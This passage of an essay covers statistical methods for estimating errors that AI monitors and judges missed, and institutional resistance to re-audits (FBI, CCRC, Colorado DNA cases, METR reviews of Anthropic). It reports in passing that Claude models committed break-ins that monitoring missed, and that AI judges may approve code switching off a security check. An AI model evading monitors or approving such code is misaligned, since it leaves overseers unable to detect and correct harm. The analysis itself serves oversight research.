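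The estimate becomes imprecise if the sample favours suspicious cases too strongly. In the team's simulation, sampling cases in proportion to their risk score made the 95% range 46% narrower. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the range 2.9 times as wide as that narrower range, because a violation with a low score was then very unlikely to enter the sample and counted very heavily in the estimate when it did.

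### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Some companies will want to skip the adjudication and rely on a sensitivity and specificity that someone measured earlier. The formula for this comes from a 1978 article on disease screening by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade other models. A tool flags some decisions that were wrong and some that were right:

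flagged share = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives the formula:

error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 6% of approvals flagged, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, the error rate is 0.03 / 0.77 = 3.9%. If the specificity is 0.94, the numerator and the error rate are both zero, because false flags alone would explain all 600 flags.

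A three-point change in specificity therefore determines whether the estimate shows a problem at all. Sensitivity matters less, because lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 raises the estimate only from 3.9% to 4.5%. Yet specificity is hard to measure precisely enough. If the tool wrongly flagged 12 of 400 sound decisions in a test, its specificity would be 0.97, give or take 1.7 points. That uncertainty alone would allow an error rate from about 1.8% to 5.9%.

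The problem gets worse as errors become rarer. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of posts break a rule and the checker wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and switches to the corrected one when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

The formula can also give a negative answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often two reviews of a scientific paper made similar points. Its classifier had a specificity of 91/94, or 0.968, so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the classifier found similarity in fewer than 3.2% of pairs. But three false flags in 94 cases are consistent with an actual false-flag rate from 1% to 9%, so the threshold is very uncertain. The researchers allowed for this by repeating the calculation 10,000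 times while randomly varying the sensitivity and specificity.

No correction can help when a tool flags nothing, because the formula then gives an error rate of zero or less, whatever the tool's sensitivity. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. The gate missed these defects because it failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed or broke a fixed rule. An AI judge often wrote notes about suspected bugs, but the developers had never connected its judgments to the gate.

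### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, takes the tool's verdicts on all decisions and subtracts the tool's average mistake. People measure that mistake on a random sample:

error rate = flagged share overall − (flagged share in the sample − wrong share in the sample)

Suppose experts check a random sample of 600 of the 10,000 approvals. The tool had flagged 40 of the 600, and the experts find that 26 of the 600 were wrong. The tool therefore overcounts by 14 in 600, or 2.3 points, so the estimate is 6% − 2.3% = 3.7%. The sample alone would give 4.3%. PPI gives a lower figure because the sample happened to include more flagged approvals than the expected 36.

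This adjustment can be too strong if the tool is often wrong. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a number, usually between 0 and 1, that depends on how well the tool's verdicts track the experts'. In this example the best value is about a half, which gives 4.0%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically and in simulations. PPI was more precise than the Rogan-Gladen formula. For yes-or-no verdicts, PPI++ did as well as any method can with a random sample, and it is equivalent in large samples to averaging the error rates within the flagged and unflagged groups. That is the two-stage calculation again. The two-stage design does better still here because it deliberately checks more flagged approvals than a random sample would. Applying the formulas to the example, with 600 expert checks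 each time, gives these margins:

| Method | How the 600 are chosen | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' sample alone | At random | ±1.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | At random | ±2.2 |
| PPI | At random | ±1.7 |
| PPI++ | At random | ±1.3 |
| Two-stage | 200 flagged, 400 unflagged | ±1.0 |

For this tool, the Rogan-Gladen formula and plain PPI are both worse than ignoring the tool altogether.

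PPI works even if the tool's mistakes are correlated with the first judge's, because experts review some of the decisions that both approved. However, the choice of cases for expert review must not depend on whether the decisions were wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier answers do not influence which cases are chosen next. If experts who find an error then look for similar ones, they should either use a version designed for that or leave the extra cases out of the estimate.

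### Adjudicators who miss errors

All these margins are calculated as if the adjudicators were never wrong. If they sometimes are, a measured sensitivity is only a rate of agreement with them, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out. An auditor who knows the adjudicators' error rates can correct for their mistakes, but only if those mistakes are independent of the tool's.

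The correction can be large. For part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that a strong model had failed to classify, one annotator judged 41% of the labels wrong. After correcting for the errors this annotator tended to miss, Guo estimated that 57% were wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had two people independently review 80 of the chatbot's conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in nine, and eight conversations were on both lists. Most of the disagreements were real defects that one reviewer had missed. There were probably other defects that both missed, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many.

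### Capture-recapture

The mathematician George Pólya worked out the estimate for two proofreaders, as Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, describes. If one finds a errors, the other finds b, and c errors are on both lists, the total is about:

a × b / c

The second proofreader found c of the a errors that the first found. If the two work independently, the second should have found the same share of all the errors, and b divided by that share gives the total. For the chatbot reviewers, the formula gives 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17 defective conversations. They found 16 between them, so they would have missed about one.

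The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals, by marking the ones they catch and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. A re-audit can use two tools in place of two catches. Suppose that adjudicators confirm 300 errors flagged by one tool and 200 by another, with 150 flagged by both. The estimated total is 300 × 200 / 150 = 400. The tools found 350 different errors between them, so about 50 remain undetected.

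Now suppose there are another 600 errors that neither tool can detect. The three counts and the estimate would stay the same. Shared blind spots always make the estimate too low, and two language models probably have many.

False flags make the estimate too high because they lengthen one tool's list without adding to the overlap. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a similar example from ecology, where a laboratory mistake in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost" that nobody catches again. Adjudicators should therefore remove false flags before anyone applies the formula.

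In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested the method on AI agents' logs where the true number of actions was known. He replayed recorded agent sessions while repeatedly shutting down the relays that carried their log entries. About 7% of actions appeared in no log. Two of his three records were ordinary activity logs, and the third was the final state of the files and data the agents had changed.

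Comparing the activity logs with the final state gave a 95% range that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs were excluded for technical faults, and counting them all as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%. With only the two activity logs, the range contained the true number in 10 of the 277 runs. Both logs lost entries in the same outages, so their overlap made them look nearly complete. The two-log estimate was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of about 316 to 353 actions.

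In a simulation, Theodoro made losses 20% more likely for actions that left no trace in the final state. The range then contained the true count only 19% of the time but was hardly any wider, so an auditor could not have detected the failure from the results. Auditors have to look at how the records or tools were made to judge whether they are independent. For a re-audit, a language model and a search for physical evidence, such as a package in a public repository, would be a better pair than two language models.

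### Latent class models

With at least three tools, an auditor can try to estimate the error rate without any adjudication by fitting a latent class model. In this model, each decision is either right or wrong, but which one is unobserved, and each tool has its own sensitivity and specificity. Software then searches for the error rate, sensitivities and specificities that best reproduce how often each combination of verdicts occurs.

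Three tools can produce eight combinations of verdicts. The shares of decisions that receive each combination must add up to 100%, so they give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the error rate, three sensitivities and three specificities. These can be solved for, but only by assuming that the tools' mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed, and no information is left to test that assumption. Two tools give three numbers for five unknowns, which is too few.

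If the tools share a misconception, the model will treat their shared answer as the truth. For example, if three language models all approve code that switches off a security check, their agreement counts as evidence that the code is fine and that all three are reliable. This is a serious weakness because Kohli found that nine models were worth only about two independent judges.

Asking one model several times does not help. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models judge the same 250 items repeatedly. In every setting examined, a model's repeated verdicts on an item were correlated strongly enough to invalidate the simple statistical model that treats them as independent.

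An auditor with four or more tools can look for leftover correlation between them. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) suggests checking whether judges still agree too often after allowing for uncertainty about the right answers, and using a more complex statistical model if they do. But a mistake that every tool makes looks like a correct answer, so the auditor still needs some adjudicated cases, and I would trust four hundred of them over any number of extra models.

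### When a sample contains no errors

If the experts had found no errors among the 400 unflagged approvals, the standard error formula would have given zero, as though they had proved that none of the 9,400 was wrong.

The rule of three gives a more sensible answer. If none of n randomly chosen decisions is wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ when the true rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. For 400 clean checks the limit is 0.75%, so the unflagged group could still contain about 70 wrong approvals.

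Zhang and colleagues apply the rule to the chatbot's gate. The gate caught none of 23 known defects, so its sensitivity could be as high as 3/23, or 13%.

Ruling out rare errors this way takes many checks. To show that fewer than one closed alert in 10,000 hid a real attack, a company would need 30,000 checks that found no missed attacks. The rule also assumes that the checkers would recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the upper limit on the error rate doubles.

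### Applying an old rate to the present

If a company finds that 3.9% of its approvals from 2024 were wrong, its managers will want to know what that means for its current approvals, which involve other reviewers, other tasks and newer models.

Even the tool's sensitivity and specificity may not carry over. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade biology answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's uncorrected grades put it 13 points behind. Correcting both models' grades with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points.

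The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. This judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by this score, so a low score magnifies any mismatch. Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting range was too wide to be useful. PPI++ put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points instead of five.

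Fiedler recommends comparing the judge's quality across models before sharing a correction between them, but a good result does not guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the judge's quality did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma nine points behind when the models were practically level.

Suppose the company with the 2024 approvals uses a tool whose specificity was 0.97 on the old model's answers but is 0.94 on the new model's. A flagged share of 6% would then mean an error rate of zero, but the old correction would give 3.9%.

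A change in the mix of tasks is easier to handle, provided the re-audit recorded an error rate for each type. Suppose that 80% of the old approvals were chat answers, of which 2% were wrong, and 20% were code, of which 11.5% were wrong. The overall error rate is then the 3.9% found earlier. If code now makes up half the work and the rate for each type stays the same, the overall rate rises to 6.8%. This projection fails if the new model's faults are subtler than the old one's, or if the reviewers have changed.

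To assess whether the Virginia estimate could apply to other states, Walsh and colleagues compared how often courts dismissed felony cases in 1985. Virginia dismissed 33%, compared with an average of 16% in the states they examined, but those states ranged from 1% to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant. They concluded that the estimate might extend to other places "with caution". Dismissal rates for all felonies seem to be weak evidence about wrongful convictions for rape. The National Institute of Justice also stresses that the 2012 figures come from one state, one 15-year period and cases with surviving evidence.

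Applying the estimate to later cases is even harder. Police can now test DNA before a rape trial, which should prevent many of the mistakes the Virginia study found. DNA testing would do little for a robbery case that depends on a witness's memory and has no DNA to test.

Unlike Virginia, an AI company can draw a fresh sample. If it checks 300 randomly chosen approvals from this month and the old rate still holds, it should find about 12 errors. Finding 24 would be good evidence that the rate had risen. The company must use the same tool, standards and adjudicators for both periods, or it may conclude that the reviewer got worse when only the check got stricter. If the newest model is already doing the approving, the company may have no stronger tool to check it with, so some of the model's errors will stay hidden until there is one.

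## Why institutions resist re-audits and disclosure

A company or public body can resist a re-audit without refusing it, by agreeing to a review and then running it so narrowly and slowly that few of the people affected ever hear the result. The US Justice Department's review of 13 FBI examiners, from 1996 to 2004, is probably the best-documented example.

### The 1996 task force

In 1994 Frederic Whitehurst, a scientist at the FBI Laboratory, told the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, that colleagues were fabricating evidence and presenting unscientific conclusions. The department set up a task force in January 1996. The Inspector General upheld some of the allegations in April 1997, and the task force then concentrated on 13 examiners criticised in that report. Its job was to find convictions that had relied on their work, have scientists check the work, and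 send the results to the prosecutors. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *An Assessment of the 1996 Department of Justice Task Force Review* (2014) gives the numbers:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases found that involved the 13 examiners | 7,609 |
| Cases that ended in a conviction | 2,893 |
| Cases sent to scientists | 338 |
| Cases the scientists reviewed | 312, with 402 defendants |
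| Defendants known to have received the scientist's report | 15 |

A steep fall is not suspicious in itself, because many of the convictions probably did not depend on laboratory evidence. But the surviving records don't show how many cases dropped out for that reason.

The FBI took almost five years to identify the 64 defendants on death row, and the task force sent only eight of their cases to scientists. Texas executed one of the 64, Benjamin Boyle, four days after the 1997 report came out and before the FBI had identified his case. The prosecutor later said the laboratory evidence had been material to the conviction, and a scientist found the analysis unsupportable and the testimony overstated. Four days was too short for a scientific review, but the department could have warned Texas. It never told state authorities that the examiners' work might affect death sentences, so they had no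 reason to consider a delay.

### How the review shrank and slowed

The FBI would not search for cases from before 1985, because it had no computerised index of them. According to notes of a 1998 telephone call, there was a handwritten log of hair and fibre cases from 1982 to 1987, and the laboratory had shown it could retrieve old reports. The Inspector General found no sign that anyone had asked how much work a manual search would take.

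Officials later dropped 18 more categories of case. Some exclusions made sense, such as convictions that a court had already reversed. Others removed people who had died, been deported, or should have finished their sentences more than six years earlier. A wrongful conviction can still make a released prisoner lose a job or a home, and can lengthen any later sentence.

The limits on dates and examiners also excluded Santae Tribble and Kirk Odom, two of the three men whose exonerations preceded the FBI's larger hair comparison review. Tribble spent 27 years in prison and Odom more than 21.

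Even within its scope, the task force did not follow up its worst finding. By 1999 it knew that the hair examiner Michael Malone was consistently unreliable, yet it never reviewed all his cases. Scientists found problems in about 96% of the cases they did review. The FBI had not disciplined Malone, and in 2002 it took him back as a contractor to do background checks. He did this work until the Inspector General raised the matter in 2014.

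The task force never had more than two lawyers and three paralegals, plus a few interns and clerks. Only one person, who had started as a student intern, stayed throughout. In September 1999 the FBI moved its own team of paralegals to other work for seven months.

The scientists who checked Malone's work lived in New York and Texas, and the FBI waited until it had enough cases to justify flying the scientists to Washington. Each case took them about an hour, except Boyle's, which took 16. The 162 cases therefore required less than five weeks of full-time work, but the FBI spread them over more than five years. Donald Gates waited in prison for over seven months for a review that took 45 minutes. Because the scientists only had to read documents, the FBI could have sent files to an office near one of them from the start, as it began doing after September 2001.

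One of the two, Cathryn Levine, resigned after the first week. The FBI's terms prevented her from keeping her notes and from reporting Malone to the ethics committee of a forensic board they both belonged to. The FBI did not replace her.

The FBI also told the scientists to judge the work by the methods of its time, without re-examining any hairs. That is a fair test of whether an examiner acted reasonably, but it can't establish whether his conclusions were correct. The FBI had been using mitochondrial DNA testing on hair since 1996, but the Inspector General found only one case in the review where anyone used it, on a court's order.

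Prosecutors decided first whether the laboratory evidence had been material to the conviction, and later whether to show the defendant the scientist's report. They knew the cases and had the files, so the department had a practical reason to ask them. But a prosecutor who concludes that the evidence was material and unreliable undermines a conviction his own office won. When prosecutors did not say whether the evidence was material, the task force could send the case to the scientists anyway. It had no similar fallback when they did not disclose a report, and the department had decided not to contact defence lawyers.

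The task force's standard covering letters did not include the scientists' findings. At first they included a request for copies of anything prosecutors disclosed to the defence. In 2000 a new lead lawyer dropped this request because nobody was tracking the answers. The files contain letters to 13 of the 402 defendants, and court records show that two more received the reports. Prosecutors had said they intended to inform another 43, so the true number may be higher.

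Defendants who were not sent their reports could spend extra years in prison. Prosecutors in Washington never gave Gates his, and DNA testing exonerated him about six years after they received it. John Huffington learned of his from a journalist more than 12 years late. Anthony Bragdon received his after a four-month delay, and a court overturned his conviction because of the report.

The Inspector General credits the task force with working diligently on an unprecedented job. Most of the delays had ordinary explanations, such as an old database, a travel budget or a change of staff. Together, the delays left most defendants uninformed without anyone having to oppose disclosure.

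### Britain's review of its own refusals

The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) investigates possible miscarriages of justice in England, Wales and Northern Ireland after ordinary appeals have failed. It can send a case back to court if there is a real possibility that the court will overturn the conviction. It is now rechecking applications that it once refused, because DNA testing has improved.

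Victor Nealon spent 17 years in prison for attempted rape. The Criminal Cases Review Commission (CCRC) rejected his applications twice before testing arranged by his lawyers found another man's DNA. According to The Justice Gap's *CCRC twice failed to arrange DNA testing to exonerate Andrew Malkinson*, an internal report in February 2013 called for a "trawl for similar cases". In 2014 the journalist Bob Woffinden urged the CCRC to apply the lesson of Nealon's case to Andrew Malkinson, who was in prison for rape. CCRC staff recorded that they saw no reasonable basis for more testing, and in 2020 the CCRC rejected Malkinson's application for the second time. DNA evidence cleared him in 2023, ten years after the internal report.

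The CCRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) concludes that the trawl proposed after Nealon's case never took place. The current one began in August 2023, shortly after Malkinson's exoneration. In April 2024 the CCRC announced that it had identified almost 5,500 people convicted of murder or rape before 2016 whose applications it had turned down. The first phase selects cases where the offender's identity was disputed, since DNA rarely helps when a defendant claims self-defence or consent. Investigators then look for new forensic opportunities, and the last phase reopens cases with important new evidence.

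Interns did much of the first phase, and had reduced more than 900 cases to 270 when The Justice Gap published *Miscarriage of justice watchdog using interns to conduct critical re-examination*. The article reports an objection from Malkinson's solicitor, Emily Bolton. The CCRC replied that this was a preliminary sift and that borderline cases stayed in. A later objection seems stronger, because spotting a missed DNA test is harder than telling whether a defendant claimed self-defence, which an intern can probably do. In The Justice Gap's *CCRC to revisit more than 1,200 murder and rape cases*, Matt Foot of APPEAL, the charity that represented Malkinson, warned that investigators without independent DNA experts could wrongly conclude that no opportunity existed.

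By late 2024, the CCRC had moved 1,247 cases into the second phase and received an extra £250,000 from the government. These are the figures at the end of March 2026:

| Stage | Cases |
|---|---|
| Identified, after corrections to old records | 5,695 |
| Passed to the second phase | 2,553 |
| Assessed in the second phase | 728 |
| Led to further inquiries | 69 |
| Produced new forensic evidence | 3 |

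The CCRC expected about a quarter of the cases to reach the second phase, but 45% did, which is some evidence that the sift was not too harsh. Rereading a random sample of the rejected cases would be a better test.

Some of the new forensic evidence supports the original conviction. Three results from 728 assessments is a low yield, but some of the 69 inquiries may still produce more. The CCRC plans to assess 400 to 600 cases a year for four years. At 400 a year, it would complete 1,600 of the 1,827 cases still waiting. It can finish the phase only if funding continues until 2030.

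Nobody from outside had inspected the CCRC's casework in nearly 30 years until January 2026. The inspectors, from the body that inspects the Crown Prosecution Service, found the staff's recommendations sound in all 60 cases they examined, but criticised the quality assurance system. Even if the 60 were a random sample, by the rule of three up to 5% of recommendations could still be unsound. The Justice Gap's *Record number of CCRC applications* (2026) reports that the inspection did not look at complex cases, and that the CCRC's performance targets mostly reward closing cases on time.

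### Reasons for resisting

Concern about reputation is the easiest reason to document. Before the 1997 report, the FBI objected to warning all state prosecutors because this would "tarnish" the laboratory. The objection had some merit then, since the Inspector General had not yet made any findings. It had much less once the report was public, but the department still relied on FBI field offices to contact prosecutors about individual cases.

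Disclosure can also put leaders' jobs at risk. The Law Gazette reported that the justice minister began the process of removing the CCRC's chair, Helen Pitcher, on the day the CCRC published a highly critical outside review of its handling of Malkinson's case. Other leaders could conclude that publishing such a review is dangerous. But Malkinson had already complained that Pitcher refused to apologise, so they could also conclude that she should have apologised sooner.

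Institutions also resist re-audits because they fear legal consequences, though people seldom put this reason in writing. Every confirmed error can support an appeal, a lawsuit or a regulator's case. An institution that never re-examines its decisions can truthfully say it did not know about the errors. Its lawyers may therefore advise against a written re-audit even when its engineers or scientists want one.

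Finality matters because victims need cases to end, witnesses forget, and courts could not work if every verdict stayed open. These are better reasons to refuse a retrial than to refuse to test evidence, since a test that found nothing new would leave the verdict in place. In Texas, Rodney Reed has spent decades trying to get DNA testing of the belt that prosecutors say he used to kill a woman, according to Law360's *DNA Can Prove Your Innocence*. Finality is a weaker objection for most AI decisions because nobody is emotionally invested in a preference label, though companies do need benchmarks and models that don't change every week.

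Staff shortages are often a real constraint. The CCRC received a record 1,841 applications in the year to March 2026, and investigators who reread old refusals have less time for those. *Hope lost* (Blume, 2026) reports that Minnesota's attorney general closed the state's unit for investigating wrongful convictions in July 2026. Unicorn Riot reported the closure under the headline *Minnesota Ends Conviction Review Unit With 160 Cases Still Under Investigation*. AI companies have far more money, but the people best able to recheck an old monitor are probably also testing the next model.

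An institution may also doubt the new tool for good reason. The models did poorly on TASTE, for example, so a company would be right to ignore their opinions of past research decisions. A blindly adjudicated trial on a few hundred random cases would usually show whether such doubts are justified, so an institution that refuses one is probably worried about something other than accuracy.

### Who can examine an AI developer's past decisions

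AI developers still control most of the conditions for re-audits of their own decisions. Anthropic itself decided to search for break-ins, though it found the January break-in only because it was preparing files for METR. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs, but both must agree to any extension beyond the initial eight weeks.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a broader arrangement that gives a METR team employee-like access. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove material in categories set in advance, including customer data, details of model architecture and legally privileged communications. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

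In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) explains that each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Review | Who started it | Who saw or sees the files | Who controls disclosure |
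|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 task force | Justice Department | Task force, prosecutors, scientists hired by the FBI | The original prosecutors |
| CCRC closed cases | CCRC | Its own staff | CCRC |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The METR team | METR, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI and each assessor, by agreement | Each assessor, within its scope | The assessor, subject to redactions and requested delays |

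The AI agreements let the outside reviewers speak publicly, which is an important improvement on the 1996 arrangement. Levine could not even report Malone to an ethics committee. But the companies joined voluntarily, and one that dislikes the results could decline to renew.

METR has already used its right to disagree. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

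Redactions can leave readers unable to check a report's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping rival developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of what it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion.

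METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, shows why private access matters. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A company could use the exception for privileged communications to redact the findings of an internal re-audit, by having its lawyers direct the work and then treating the findings as legal advice. METR could object to the redaction but could not reveal what the company had found.

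### Whether the US probes encourage looking back

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, Axios reported that month. The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, so it may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

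An FTC probe gives a company a reason to re-audit first, because an outsider becomes more likely to find an error that the company has ignored. But it also makes the company's own findings more dangerous, because the FTC may demand them.

Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a re-audit would find a serious past error. Finding and disclosing the error would cost it $50 million. If the company doesn't look, there is a 20% chance that someone else finds the error, and the cost is then $150 million because the company appears negligent:

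cost of looking = 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million

cost of not looking = 0.3 × 0.2 × $150 million = $9 million

The company saves money by not looking. If a probe raises the chance of outside discovery to 40%, not looking costs $18 million and the re-audit becomes the cheaper choice. But if the probe also doubles the cost of errors that the company finds itself, looking costs $30 million and the company again prefers not to know. (The example leaves out the benefit of fixing the error, which may be larger than any fine.)

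The effect of the FTC's probes depends heavily on how the agency treats errors that companies find and report themselves. If it punishes a company mainly for what it volunteered, others will probably keep fewer records. There is little evidence on this yet. Anthropic disclosed its break-ins before the FTC confirmed the subpoenas, so those disclosures can't show how companies behave under investigation.

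### Comparing the remedies

Independent reviewers help by making it more likely that outsiders will discover past errors. They are most useful when they can choose cases and inspect a random sample of what the company cleared. A reviewer who sees only the files the company selects adds less, because the company may not know which files matter, as Anthropic's missing transcripts showed.

Reviews also need a trigger that doesn't depend on the institution's willingness. The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) describes a proposed law that would require a review of past cases whenever an officer goes to prison for serious misconduct. Akoo's *Trew's Law* (2026) makes the same case for APPEAL. The CCRC's *Crown Court quashes 1970s convictions involving corrupt police officer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports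 that a court quashed two men's January 1972 convictions because of a corrupt officer, Derek Ridgewell. The men were 17 and 18 when they were convicted, and they waited more than 54 years for the convictions to be quashed.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule for its monitors and recheck a sample of everything else a monitor cleared whenever it confirms that the monitor missed a serious incident. The same rule would have led the 1996 task force to all of Malone's cases. The CCRC has similarly arranged to be notified if a crime-scene DNA profile it has flagged later matches someone in the national database.

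A duty to disclose covers errors that an institution already knows about. US prosecutors had such a duty in 1996 under *Brady v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court's 1963 decision requiring them to hand over evidence that is favourable to the defendant and material to guilt or punishment. A later ruling defined evidence as material if it had a reasonable probability of changing the result, so prosecutors had to predict whether it would. The Inspector General concluded that the department should have required federal prosecutors to disclose every report in which a scientist found material evidence unreliable. That requirement would have left less room for judgment. A rule for AI developers should also set a deadline, name the recipients and require proof that they received the notice.

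Disclosure duties do little to make institutions re-audit past decisions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but a developer that never searches its old transcripts won't discover any incidents in them to report. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have applied to the Claude break-ins. A strict duty to disclose could even discourage a company from searching when it would otherwise have done so privately and fixed what it found.

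Protecting institutions that report their own errors makes re-audits less costly for them. In the example, cutting the cost of a self-reported error from $50 million to $25 million lowers the cost of the re-audit to $7.5 million, which is less than the $9 million cost of not re-auditing. US aviation has used this approach since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports. If a violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive the penalty. Pilots may trust the system partly because NASA cannot punish them.

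A re-audit would need different terms, since the errors may be years old. The deadline should run from the day the company confirms the error, and the company should be protected only if it tells the people affected. That protection should cover fines for the original mistake, but not lying about it afterwards, and victims should remain free to sue. Without those limits, a company could report a long list of old errors just to escape responsibility for them.

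## What it costs to correct the errors found

Even with protection from fines, an institution that finds old errors has to pay to put them right. The costs fall into five groups:

| Cost | In a DNA laboratory | In an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Rereading old case files | Searching transcripts, rechecking labels |
| Confirming them | Retesting samples | Expert rulings, reruns |
| Notifying people | Tracing defendants and victims | Tracing users and outside organisations |
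| Undoing the effects | Appeals, retrials, new investigations | Correcting data, retraining or withdrawing models |
| Delaying current work | Longer waits for new cases | Less testing and monitoring of new models |

Budgets for correcting errors tend to cover billed expenses rather than delays to other work. When Colorado reviewed one DNA analyst's work, it set aside millions of dollars for retests and retrials but at first spent almost none of it. Meanwhile, victims in new cases waited more than a year for results.

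### Colorado's review of one analyst

In September 2023, an intern at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) noticed irregularities in the data of Yvonne Woods, who had tested DNA there for 29 years. Misconduct, rather than a better tool, prompted the review that followed. Prosecutors said Woods had manipulated and omitted data to work faster, and a judge sentenced her to ten years in prison in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Former Colorado crime analyst gets 10-year prison sentence for manipulating DNA data* (2026). The review's costs are still a useful guide, because an institution that doubts its old decisions has to do much the same work whatever caused the doubt.

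CBI decided to check all of her roughly 10,800 cases, and by early 2025 it had listed 1,003 as affected. The state had provided about $7.4 million, with $3 million for private laboratories to retest evidence and $4.4 million to reimburse prosecutors for reviews and retrials. The Denver Gazette's *Colorado’s DNA scandal* (2025) reported that prosecutors and police had requested only 14 retests and that the state had spent $67,687, less than 1% of the money. Two of the 14 retests were for cases not on CBI's list.

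Some affected cases had never led to charges, had ended in acquittal, or had strong evidence besides the DNA. But only prosecutors and police could see the list, so defendants depended on them to pass on the information, as in the 1996 FBI review. Private laboratories later charged CBI about $2,000 a case, so retesting all 1,003 would have cost about $2 million, and the price of testing was not the obstacle.

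The search for errors cost far more than the retests. The Colorado Office of the State Auditor's *Forensic Services Section DNA Evidence Testing* (2026) found that the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) moved most of its DNA scientists to the review in the last two months of 2023 and spent about half of their time on it in 2024. CBI had about 16 scientists doing casework and expects each to complete 90 to 100 cases a year. The review therefore took up the time needed for roughly 900 to 1,000 new cases. Private laboratories would have charged nearly $2 million to test that many.

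By February 2025, 2,448 cases were waiting, including 1,462 sexual assaults. CBI's estimated wait for a sexual assault case (the time within which it finishes 80% of them) had risen from 263 days in mid-2023 to 560. The review does not explain the whole delay, because the estimate for all DNA cases had already risen from 145 to 281 days in the year before mid-2023, when two experienced scientists resigned and others took long leave.

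CBI could not quickly reduce its delays by hiring, because a new DNA scientist takes about two years to train. Instead, lawmakers let it spend the unused $3 million on sending new sexual assault cases to private laboratories. By January 2026, the estimated wait for those cases had fallen to 261 days, about the same as before the intern's discovery. The auditor did not assess the review of Woods's work itself, to avoid interfering with her prosecution.

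An independent check in Denver suggests that CBI's risk ratings missed some important cases. Denver7 (2026) reports that CBI identified 27 affected sexual assault cases in the city and rated three high-risk. The city's own laboratory reviewed Woods's cases and added ten more for testing. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it obtained usable DNA profiles in 11 of the 13 cases, and six of the profiles led to potential suspects through the national DNA database. If those six profiles came from different cases, at least three came from cases CBI had not rated high-risk.

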